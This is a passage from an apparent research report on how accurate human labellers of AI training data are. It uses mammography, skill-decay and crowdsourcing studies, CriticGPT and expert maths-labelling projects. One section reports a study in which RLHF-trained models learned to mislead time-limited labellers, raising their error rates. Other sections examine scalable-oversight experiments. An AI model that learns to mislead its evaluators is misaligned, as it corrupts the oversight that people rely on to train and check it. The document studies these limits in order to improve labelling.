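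Radiology has much larger samples. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer read thousands of mammograms a year, and biopsies later confirm many of the cancers. They can miss a cancer, as a labeller can approve a faulty solution, or raise a false alarm, as a labeller can reject a sound one. (Medical papers call the false alarm a "false positive", which is the reverse of the usage for labels here.)

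In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of them from women with cancer. The 21 who routinely read mammograms caught 84.7% of the cancers, and the other seven caught 84.3%. But the routine readers correctly cleared 66.0% of the healthy women, while the others cleared 56.4%.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a reader tells the two kinds of case apart:

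d′ = z(share of cancers caught) + z(share of healthy women cleared)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, however many cases a reader flags. Calculated from the pooled results, d′ was about 1.44 for the routine readers and 1.17 for the others. The routine readers were therefore better at telling the cases apart, not just more reluctant to flag them, although they had fewer false alarms and did not catch more cancers.

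A much larger American study, led by Diana Buist of Group Health Research Institute, had similar results. The institute says the study used data on 120 radiologists and 783,965 screening mammograms. Radiologists who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. Cancer detection was highest among radiologists for whom at least one mammogram in five was diagnostic, meaning that it followed up a symptom or an earlier suspicious finding. This may be because diagnostic work gives radiologists more feedback on whether their suspicions were right, though the study did not test this.

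Other studies disagree. According to *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, several studies have found no link between reading volume and the share of cancers caught, others have found a positive link, and one found a curved relationship. Results for healthy women are similarly mixed. *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases* found no significant difference between American radiologists who read fewer than 5,000 cases a year and those who read more. It included only 16 American radiologists, with more than 15 years of experience, and their experience may have made up for a low current volume. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* cites Norwegian data in which performance was best at 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year and the share of cancers caught declined above that.

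None of these comparisons assigned radiologists to high or low volumes at random, so good readers may choose to read more. Individual radiologists also differ more than the groups do. Among the 28 radiologists, the share of cancers caught ranged from 63% to 97% in both groups. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, which covered 106,093 screens, the share ranged from 51.5% to 75% across radiologists, and months of experience had almost no correlation with the cancer detection rate (r = 0.06).

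Regulators nevertheless require recent practice on top of a medical qualification. The United States requires readers to interpret 960 mammograms every two years, while European countries require at least 5,000 a year. The principle applies to labelling too, but the numbers don't, because a mathematician who grades four long proofs a day would need about five years to grade 5,000. The wide variation between individuals plausibly applies to labellers as well, which is a reason to test each one on items with known answers rather than rely on job title or years of experience.

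### Skill after a break

A labeller may have learned the relevant mathematics ten years ago and not used it since. Medical educators have measured how skills fade after training, mostly in novices and mostly for manual tasks.

*The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* compared trainees who kept practising a suturing task at home with others who stopped. Error scores were about 6 to 7 before training, and both groups had a median of 1.3 after it. Six months later, the median was still 1.3 for those who kept practising but had risen to 3.8 for those who stopped, a loss of roughly half their improvement.

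*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that novices kept an estimated 68% of their reduction in errors after a year (uncertainty range 25% to 92%). Most of the additional errors were dropped needles and threads. Needless punctures of the practice tube, arguably the more serious mistake, hardly changed.

How fast skills fade depends on the task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that emergency airway skills declined after four to six months, but skill at inserting dialysis catheters declined only after a year. Losses were generally greater after longer breaks, but their size varied widely. One group of surgical residents completely lost their skill at a simulated shoulder procedure within six months, while anaesthetists in another study retained 80% of their airway skills.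 *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* also reports conflicting results, with skills lasting 14 months in some studies and fading after six months in others.

These findings are only an analogy for labelling. Tying a suture relies on coordination, whereas judging a proof relies on remembered definitions and a sense of which steps tend to go wrong. A labeller can look up a forgotten definition, but one who no longer senses that a step is suspicious has no reason to look anything up. Suturing tests cannot show whether that sense fades in months or in decades. A short retest before a project starts would avoid the need to know, because it measures the labeller's present ability whatever the cause.

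### Long sessions

Even a fluent expert reads the two-hundredth item differently from the tenth. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme. They numbered the readings within each run of work without a break of 15 minutes or more, and adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists.

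| Position in batch | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60 | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% |

Between positions 10 and 300, the share of missed cancers rose from 11.4% to 17.6%, while false alarms became rarer. Converting these rates to d′, a measure of how well the radiologists could tell the cases apart, gives 2.83 at position 10 and 2.78 at position 300. Their ability therefore barely changed, but they became less willing to call a case suspicious. The equivalent in labelling would be a drift towards approval, which would add to the error that labellers of difficult material already tend to make.

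Tiredness and haste are both possible causes. The median reading time fell from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150, but Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounts for only 17% of the effect on cancers caught. They also point to expectation, since fewer than 1% of the women had cancer and a reader who has seen a long run of normal images expects another. Labellers who mark a strong model's solutions would be in a similar position, because nearly all of those solutions are correct.

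The Norwegian data did not include cancers found between screenings, so a cancer counted as missed only if the other radiologist flagged it. When both radiologists missed a tumour, the case counted as two correct readings. True detection rates were therefore lower than those in the table. Agreement between two labellers similarly hides the mistakes they share.

The evidence for shorter sessions is weaker. Backmann and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists caught less and raised fewer alarms over the course of 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans, but the effect did not appear in sequences of 27 to 50 mammograms. In a randomised trial with a median batch of 35, changing the order of the images for the second reader did not affect cancer detection. European guidelines from 2006 state that performance starts to decline at 30 to 40 minutes, based mainly on expert opinion.

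The drift plausibly also occurs in labelling work that consists of many quick, similar decisions, such as choosing between short answers or approving routine steps. It is only an analogy for research-level proofs, which take much longer to judge. Mathematicians in *Hard2Verify* spent an average of 90 minutes on each response, enough time for a radiologist to read 200 mammograms at 27 seconds each. Attention might instead flag within a single long solution, so that late steps get less scrutiny than early ones, but the mammogram data can't show whether this happens. A developer could test it by placing the same known error early in some copies of a solution and late in others.

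## Controlled tests of hired labellers

Planting known errors is also a good way to measure how often hired labellers miss them. Several research groups have tested hired labellers on items whose correct labels the researchers already knew or had set themselves. The early tests used untrained people and easy material.

### Crowd labels on easy tasks

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could replace expert labellers. They picked five language tasks they expected non-experts to learn easily and collected ten labels for every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

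In the simplest task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority vote differed from the experts' answer key only once, when the key wrongly listed the president of Egypt as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers disagreed with the key on that passage. In another task, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote of ten workers matched the expert labels on 89.7% of the pairs, slightly below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts.

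Rating the emotions in news headlines was harder. Snow and colleagues measured how closely each labeller's ratings rose and fell with the experts' average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A single expert reached 0.60 and a single worker 0.43, but the average of four workers reached 0.61. Matching one expert took two workers for anger and nine for surprise, and ten were not enough for fear. Weighting each worker's vote by their record on items with known answers raised accuracy on the sentence pairs by about 4 percentage points.

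Eighteen years later, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared how crowdworkers, students, a language model (Google's Gemma 3 27B) and an expert labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The expert was a doctoral student with experience of this kind of labelling. In the easier version of the task, labellers chose which aspects of the restaurant a sentence was about, such as food or price, and whether the opinion of each was positive or negative. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect. Three crowdworkers and three students labelled each sentence, and a majority vote within each group decided its label.

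Donhauser and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences, for which two experts had settled the reference labels. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses a label or adds an extra one.

| | Crowdworkers | Students | Language model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, easier version | 79 | 63 | 97 | 87 |
| Agreement, harder version | 32 | 51 | 90 | 72 |
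| Trained model (LLaMA 3.1 8B), easier version | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Trained model (LLaMA 3.1 8B), harder version | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered on the easier version, but on the harder one the gap between the best and worst labels grew to six points. Although restaurant reviews require no special knowledge, the harder version's rules were difficult to follow, and crowdworkers often marked too many words or split one phrase into several labels. Two students also misread the easier rules and marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as neutral. Student agreement was only about 50 in two of the five batches, compared with over 80 in the others. The other students probably outvoted the two who misread the rules, since the model trained on student labels did as well as the models trained on other labels.

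The language model's high agreement is between five runs of the same model, which can repeat the same mistake each time. Its labels were about as useful for training as the students'. The expert's advantage may come partly from shared conventions. The expert had helped produce the original labels for these reviews and mostly confirmed them. The experts who labelled the test sentences also followed similar rules about where a phrase starts and ends.

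### Why pooling fails on hard questions

Four ordinary readers can replace an expert at labelling headlines because they all understand headlines and make different mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put questions of very different difficulty to more than 420 people recruited online with no expertise required.

| Questions | One person correct | Majority vote correct |
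|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| Facts that take a web search (FACTS Search) | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| Long reading passages (QuALITY) | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9.5% | 12.5% |

Majority voting added 11 points on the search questions but only 3 on Humanity's Last Exam. A vote can only select an answer that several people reached independently, and hardly anyone knew the answers to the hardest questions. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the majority vote scored less than 20 points above that.

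These people answered the questions themselves, whereas a labeller usually judges someone else's answer, so the percentages are not label error rates. But they show how little of the relevant knowledge an untrained labeller would have.

### Programmers and planted bugs

Researchers can use code review to test labellers who do have relevant skills. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to label training data for ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review one piece of code. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but they declined only 4% of tasks, typically because the task was broken or not in English.

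To get code with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an AI critic, a language model that writes criticisms of code, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

Other contractors and two AI critics then reviewed the altered code. The critics were ChatGPT, with suitable instructions, and CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to find faults in code. Contractors then graded the reviews without knowing who had written them, but with a description of the bug. Their task was much easier than the reviewers' because they only had to look for a particular bug in each review. They agreed more often on whether a review mentioned the bug than on anything else they graded.

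Both critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and graders preferred the critics' reviews more than 80% of the time. In one published example, from a separate set of security questions, CriticGPT spotted a bug in a program written by ChatGPT. The program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass.

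The choice of bugs does not explain the critics' lead. Contractors had selected bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which made the test harder for the AI critics. CriticGPT had an advantage because most of its training data contained bugs of this kind, but ChatGPT, which lacked that training, also beat the contractors. McAleese and colleagues ran a second test on natural errors that a labeller had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. This set favours people, since it leaves out everything the first labeller missed. Even there, graders preferred CriticGPT's review to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons.

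McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews and give three main reasons for the missed bugs. The most important is that contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, despite the time they spent. The second is that they lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. The third is that some of the bugs were very hard to spot. Higher pay or better instructions might lead to longer reviews, but they would not teach a reviewer an unfamiliar library.

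### Problems in "flawless" training data

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

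The critique probably helped reviewers see problems they would otherwise have missed, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average to begin with. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, for instance, that 24% would be 6% of the total, no more than an unaided second labeller found. A critique can also lead a reviewer to mark down a sound answer. The figures are good evidence that some answers labelled "flawless" had serious problems, but neither is the label error rate of ChatGPT's training data.

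### People and critics together

The AI critics reported invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than the contractors, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In the file example, CriticGPT followed its correct warning with a complaint that the program opened files only for reading, which was all the task seemed to need. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust CriticGPT to write longer or shorter reviews, but they did not know which balance of real and false bugs would be best for training a model.

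In a test of people and AI working together, contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. These joint reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of unaided contractors, and they contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing bad comments. On natural errors, graders preferred the joint reviews to unaided ones in 60% of comparisons and CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided ones in 63%, so the joint reviews had no clear advantage over CriticGPT's.

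Another experiment in the same paper tested whether AI-written critiques lead to more accurate labels. It used programming-contest problems, where automatic tests show whether a solution works. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to choose the working one, without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect the critiques did not help because they had sampled many solutions to each hard problem to find one that worked, but had given the critic only one attempt at each critique. The critic could not see the bugs in the failing solutions either.

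Better reviews also don't guarantee a better model. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on labels made with a critic's help, because the comparison would have been expensive. They warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases even if they remove some human ones. Labellers who all work with the same critic will tend to miss whatever it misses.

### Labellers under time limits

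Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured label error rates directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Labellers judged whether answers from a model before and after RLHF were correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with reference labels.

The labellers for the reading questions were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance platform Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each question had two possible answers and came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The labellers for the programs were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, who could run the code and write their own tests.

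| Task | Time limit | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar questions | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Someone who tossed a coin would have an error rate of 50%, so the labellers' verdicts carried little information in most of these conditions.

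The time limits may explain some of the errors. Few people can read a passage of several thousand words in three minutes, so the reading results mainly describe people who had to skim. The limit matters less for the programming results, because ten minutes is enough to run a few tests on a short program. More time does not eliminate errors, since OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes per review and still missed many of the inserted bugs. However, nobody has tested the same items with different time limits, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from haste.

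Both models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters, and weak even by the standards of 2024. A stronger model would produce fewer wrong answers, but they would probably be harder to recognise, as they were for the AI checkers in *Hard2Verify* when the solvers were stronger. The first effect would lower labellers' error rates and the second would raise them, so these results cannot serve as an estimate for current models.

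McAleese and colleagues write that it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models", but point out that their contractors were representative of those whom OpenAI used in production. Tests of ordinary contractors can show how good the labels in real training data were, but not how well the best programmers could do. The AI critics in that comparison date from 2024, and later models would probably have a larger lead over the same contractors.

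### Expert questions with a model's help

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether non-experts could use an unreliable model to answer questions beyond their own knowledge. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model can do more than the participants but less than an expert. The experts' answers stay hidden until the end, when the researchers use them to judge how well the participants did.

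One group of participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other group answered questions about stories from QuALITY within five minutes, too little time to read the whole story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model, then another 100 without it.

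| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust it on isolated facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked it for definitions before mentioning the question, or asked about each option in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions. In the reading task, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story. These methods suit questions that break up into facts, but they would be less useful for a long proof, where the labeller has to judge the chain of reasoning itself.

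The participants seem to have made many of the same mistakes. If three people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. A vote among four people using the model was right on only 78% of the exam questions. This could happen if the same questions were too hard for everyone, or if the model misled them all in the same way.

The model also raised the participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On 84 of these questions, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would still have kept many wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because the participants knew too little to check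 them.

Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to labelling. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which labellers normally don't. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half. The choice of participants matters more. The researchers left out the strongest of the five people in each group because that person was better than the model. Those two people scored 84% and 89% without help, and including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Their scores also show how much hired non-experts can differ, even in groups of five.

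### When help makes labellers worse

Models have since overtaken ordinary labellers on many tasks, so newer tests examine whether people can still add anything to an AI's judgement. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Online workers judging whether each sentence was accurate were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. An AI system that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time.

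The AI was much less reliable on sentences where its answers varied between runs. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority label was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

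Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of workers nine different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Overall accuracy improved significantly only when workers saw search results and quotations from web pages without the AI's reasoning or verdict. On sentences that the AI had judged correctly, workers with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without it. Where the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers (64.0% against 61.5%). When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time where the AI was right, but significantly less often than unaided workers where it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When workers saw only the search results and quotations, taking majority votes on the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%.

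These benefits disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of workers had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time across the whole set without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered it. Developers who test a form of help on beginners may therefore need to retest it once those workers have become good at the task.

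The form of help also mattered in an experiment where people had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" assistance, which generally sets out evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 4 to 28 times. People also found it much harder to correct the AI when its answer was nearly right, as a strong model's faulty proof usually is, than when it was completely off the subject.

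Help from a model can also narrow what people look at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without a language model's review. They considered most of the issues the model raised valid, but tended to focus on the places it pointed to instead of searching the rest of the code. Similarly, OpenAI's contractors seldom added new comments when they edited CriticGPT's. An error the model misses may therefore get less attention than it would from an unaided reviewer.

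Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on harder material, the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. On the 122 questions in the final test, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's. They mostly adopted its correct answers and seldom corrected its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5 points, which could be chance, on those it had answered wrongly.

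The other kind of help split each question into smaller ones and gave people only the parts where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam and fell by 42 on GPQA, but each figure is based on about 15 questions at most.

Dividing the work by the AI's confidence had succeeded for fact-checking, but it barely improved accuracy here. Across all questions, the best combination of human and AI answers was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not indicate which ones. In the fact-checking study, workers had done better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, probably because they could look things up and weigh the sources. People without training had no comparable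 advantage on graduate-level science. Xu and colleagues caution that the results could be very different with experts.

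## What expert labelling projects recorded about their own labels

Most of the evidence about experts comes from projects that recruited them to label AI-written mathematics and then published some account of the labels' reliability. Some of these projects tested labellers on items with known answers, some collected several labels per item, and some had colleagues review finished labels. Published agreement rates range from about 45% to over 90%, but much of that variation comes from differences in what labellers had to agree on.

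### Step labels with an entry test

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected the PRM800K dataset to train a process reward model. A model based on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral.

Lightman and colleagues' written instructions defined a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and contained only calculations that are easy to verify. A step was positive if it also moved the solution forward, and any other step was negative. Suppose a solution has reached 5x = 6x − 14. Concluding that x = 14 is positive, rewriting the equation as 6x − 14 = 5x is neutral, and concluding that x = −14 is negative. A true statement can also be negative, for instance if it skips a calculation too long to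 check. The main text of the paper instead describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. Developers can decide later whether to count neutral steps as correct, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results when they did count them as correct. But having two descriptions of neutral makes it harder to say when a label is wrong.

Before the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, every labeller worked through 30 check questions in which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. Only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. A test of this length can exclude people who have misunderstood the task, but it is not precise. Someone who agrees with the researchers on 70% of such questions in the long run would still get the necessary 23 out of 30 about 28% of the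 time. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 more check problems into the ordinary work. They removed labellers whose quality slipped too far and used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, because it can help people notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. The researchers mostly picked solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, and only 13% of the solutions in the main phase ended in the right one. When a solution's answer didn't match the correct one, the labeller knew it contained a mistake and only had to find it. This makes it hard to approve a faulty solution outright, although a labeller can still miss the real mistake and blame a later step. Someone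 checking a proof that has no final answer can't make this comparison.

The project collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, but the researchers used only about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. They left out labels from check questions and labels from tasks the labeller could not complete. The paper does not give the number removed for each reason. If labellers gave up often, the remaining solutions are probably easier to follow than the full set.

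Lightman and colleagues' account of the data collection gives no agreement rate between labellers and no average score on the check questions, so PRM800K has no published label error rate. The 75% pass mark can't be used as one because it was only the minimum for entry. Training results are indirect evidence that many of the labels were right. Choosing from many solutions to each test problem, the resulting reward model picked one with the correct answer 78.2% of the time, more often than a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers. But a model can learn a good deal from labels with many random errors, so this result is compatible with a wide range of error rates.

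### Three matching labels out of five

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected several labels for each of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Twelve openly available models wrote the solutions, and the problems came from four public collections. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH is harder, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. The labellers had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They named the first wrong step in each solution or declared that there was none.

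Even these expert labellers found the olympiad problems difficult, though they only had to check solutions. When they were unsure how a correct solution would go, they hesitated, and they labelled more slowly and less accurately. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions, but still told them to check the model's own steps.

Three people labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth person and, if needed, a fifth labelled it too, until three labels matched. If no three of the five labels matched, the researchers discarded the solution. About 30% of all solutions dropped out during annotation. The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three labellers agreed.

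| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Annotators agree less as the problems get harder, and much less on faulty solutions than on correct ones. Part of the gap between faulty and correct solutions arises because there is only one way to mark a solution as error-free, while a faulty one may have nine steps to choose from. Three people who all see that a solution is wrong can therefore still name different steps, so the figures for faulty solutions are not comparable with agreement on a yes/no verdict.

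The table also leaves out the discarded solutions, on which the first three labellers had nearly always disagreed. Across the whole benchmark, the first three agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, but on only roughly 46% when the discarded ones are included. The rule makes the remaining labels more reliable than a single expert's, but it also makes the collection easier than the original material. A developer who built training data this way would lose many of the solutions that are hardest to label well.

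The labels confirm that a correct final answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning on harder problems. Labellers found an error in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Repeated review

Pandit and colleagues spent far more expert time on far fewer solutions. Their 52 labellers, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Turing, the company that employed them, organised one round of labelling and three rounds of review. On average, each solution took 90 minutes to label and 63 minutes to review. This adds up to 510 hours, which matches the paper's total of "over 500 hours" if the 63 minutes cover all three reviews. Each step therefore took about 16 minutes of expert time.

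Before the main work, the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, compared notes with the labellers and revised the instructions. They then spot-checked each batch as it arrived. Unlike the additional labellers on the previous benchmark, from Alibaba's Qwen team, the reviewers worked on labels that someone else had already written. A reviewer can settle a dispute by argument and keep the solution in the collection, but people tend to leave existing judgements alone, as OpenAI's contractors did when they started from an AI critic's review.

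Disputed solutions probably stayed in the dataset. The published description does not mention discarding any because labellers disagreed, and the roughly 40 solutions missing from the expected 240 (three models on 80 problems) were dropped before labelling started, for faults such as garbled output or a handful of long, dense steps. Pandit and colleagues do not report an agreement rate or how many labels each review changed. Many changes in the third review would suggest that a fourth would have found more mistakes, whereas hardly any would mean only that the reviewers had found all the errors they could see.

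Two of the project's rules affect how much a single label can be trusted. The first is that a step that builds on a wrong step also counts as wrong. One mistaken judgement about an early step can therefore make a whole run of later labels wrong, so the 1,860 labels provide less evidence than 1,860 independent judgements would. The second rule let labellers use the internet, mathematical software and language models. A labeller who relied on a model for a difficult step may have repeated its mistake, which would be a problem in a collection meant for testing AI checkers.

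### Yes/no verdicts on whole proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement rate for whole proofs. Its 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs by six AI models as correct or incorrect and briefly justified each verdict. About 84% of the problems came from high-school competitions and the rest from undergraduate ones, which only qualified judges received. Official solutions were available for some problems.

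Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. From this agreement rate, Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. With roughly 500 proofs graded twice, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from 3.6% to 6.5%. The judges approved 43% of all proofs, so chance would produce about 51% agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.80. This is much higher than the 0.34 in Uesato and colleagues' study of school-level word problems, although faulty solutions were rarer there, which tends to lower kappa.

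An experienced judge who coordinated the work looked into the disagreements. Some came from misunderstandings or unclear instructions, but most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Dekoninck and colleagues note that clarifying the instructions could not resolve these cases. In earlier studies, mathematicians who disagreed about undergraduate proofs seemed to differ mainly in their standards. Here the researchers had addressed standards in advance by rewriting the guidelines, which define what a correct proof may omit, after a pilot in which four judges graded about 300 proofs, about 35% of them twice.

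If judges mostly err by overlooking errors, most of the 5% of verdicts that are wrong are approvals. If every disagreement arose this way and the judges erred independently, approvals of faulty proofs would make up about 5% of all verdicts. Only 43% of verdicts are approvals, so about 12% of approvals would be wrong. This is an extreme case, because some disagreements had other causes, but a developer who trains a model to imitate approved proofs should expect an error rate closer to 12% than to 5%.

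Judges could also mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for fewer than 3% of proofs, even though they disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs that two judges graded. Both judges must therefore have been confident about most of the proofs they disagreed on, unless uncertain verdicts were much more common among proofs graded twice. Asking experts how sure they are would find only a minority of these mistakes. Judges could decline proofs they found too complex or convoluted, so the agreement rate does not cover some of the hardest material.

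After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues started to show judges a summary of each proof by OpenAI's o4-mini, which pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges reported that this made them faster and better at finding errors. To test for bias, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own before and after the change, and found no significant difference in agreement. This is reassuring, but two judges who read the same summary could still have overlooked the same error. O4-mini had also written nearly a third of the proofs, and it was less accurate at judging its own proofs than those of other models.

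### Points instead of verdicts

Experts appear to agree much less when they award points. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write problems close to the level of current research. Each mathematician then graded AI solutions to their own problems on a scale from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. To test the grading, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of scores. The two scores were identical in 56.2% of pairs and at most one point apart in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40.

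One of the published problems shows how two competent graders might differ. The task was to find a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind. GPT-5 found one and received 3 points. Grok 4 received 2 for a terse sketch and a formula that still contained a long sum. Another mathematician might accept the sum and give Grok 4 3 points, or object to the missing explanation and give it 1, without noticing anything the first grader missed.

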